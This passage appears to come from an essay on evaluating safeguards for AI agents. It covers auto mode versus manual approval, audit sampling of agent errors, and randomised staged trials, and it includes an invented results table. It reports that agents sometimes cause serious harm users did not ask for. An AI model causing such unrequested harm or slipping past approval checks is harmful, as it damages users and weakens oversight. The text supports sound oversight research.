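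Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval gives only rates. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Total harm of this kind would therefore fall unless auto mode led to more than 2.6 times as many flagged sessions. To check this, outsiders would need the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

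A small audit can estimate the total number of common errors. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen actions are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Agents that take 5 million actions a month would then make between 65,000 and 155,000 errors a month. But a sample of that size would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in 100,000 actions, so auditors should check a much larger share of irreversible actions.

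### Testing a safeguard in stages

A company can measure a safeguard's effect on use, displacement and total harm by first giving it to a few randomly chosen teams. Teams with and without the safeguard should work on separate projects, so that it doesn't affect the teams without it. In the City of London trial, officers with and without Tasers worked side by side, and the weapon seems to have affected both groups.

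To find out whether snapshots make people less careful, the company could compare three groups. The first has no snapshots. The second has snapshots that administrators use to repair reported mistakes, but its members aren't told about them. The third has the same snapshots, and its members are told. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of easier repairs, and comparing the last two shows how people respond to knowing about the snapshots. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents, and points out that earlier evaluations randomised neither the spending limit nor whether the agent knew about it.

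All groups should use the same version of the model. The company should record their behaviour for several weeks beforehand and for months afterwards, since habits take time to change. The logs should include actions that the agent or user considered but didn't take. Auditors should then judge a random sample of actions without knowing which group each came from, and count repair time and harm to outsiders as well as damage to the team's own files.

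This table gives invented results for an average team in a month:

| Measure | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made directly to a live database | 100 | 60 |
| Changes made through a reversible system | 0 | 400 |
| Errors in direct changes (20 units of harm each) | 5 | 3 |
| Errors in reversible changes (2 units of harm each) | 0 | 32 |
| Total harm | 100 | 124 |

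The average harm per error falls from 20 to about 3.5, but total harm rises by 24%. At most 40 of the reversible changes replaced direct ones, so at least 360 were additional. The company would still have to decide whether the extra work was worth the extra harm.

Such a trial would need about 64 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 25% change in total harm, if total harm typically varies between teams by half its average. Adjusting for each team's earlier record would reduce that number. The company could start with a few teams and add more only while errors stay well below the number that would cancel the benefit. A trial of this size would still miss rare disasters, so every group should keep the existing approval rules for irreversible actions.
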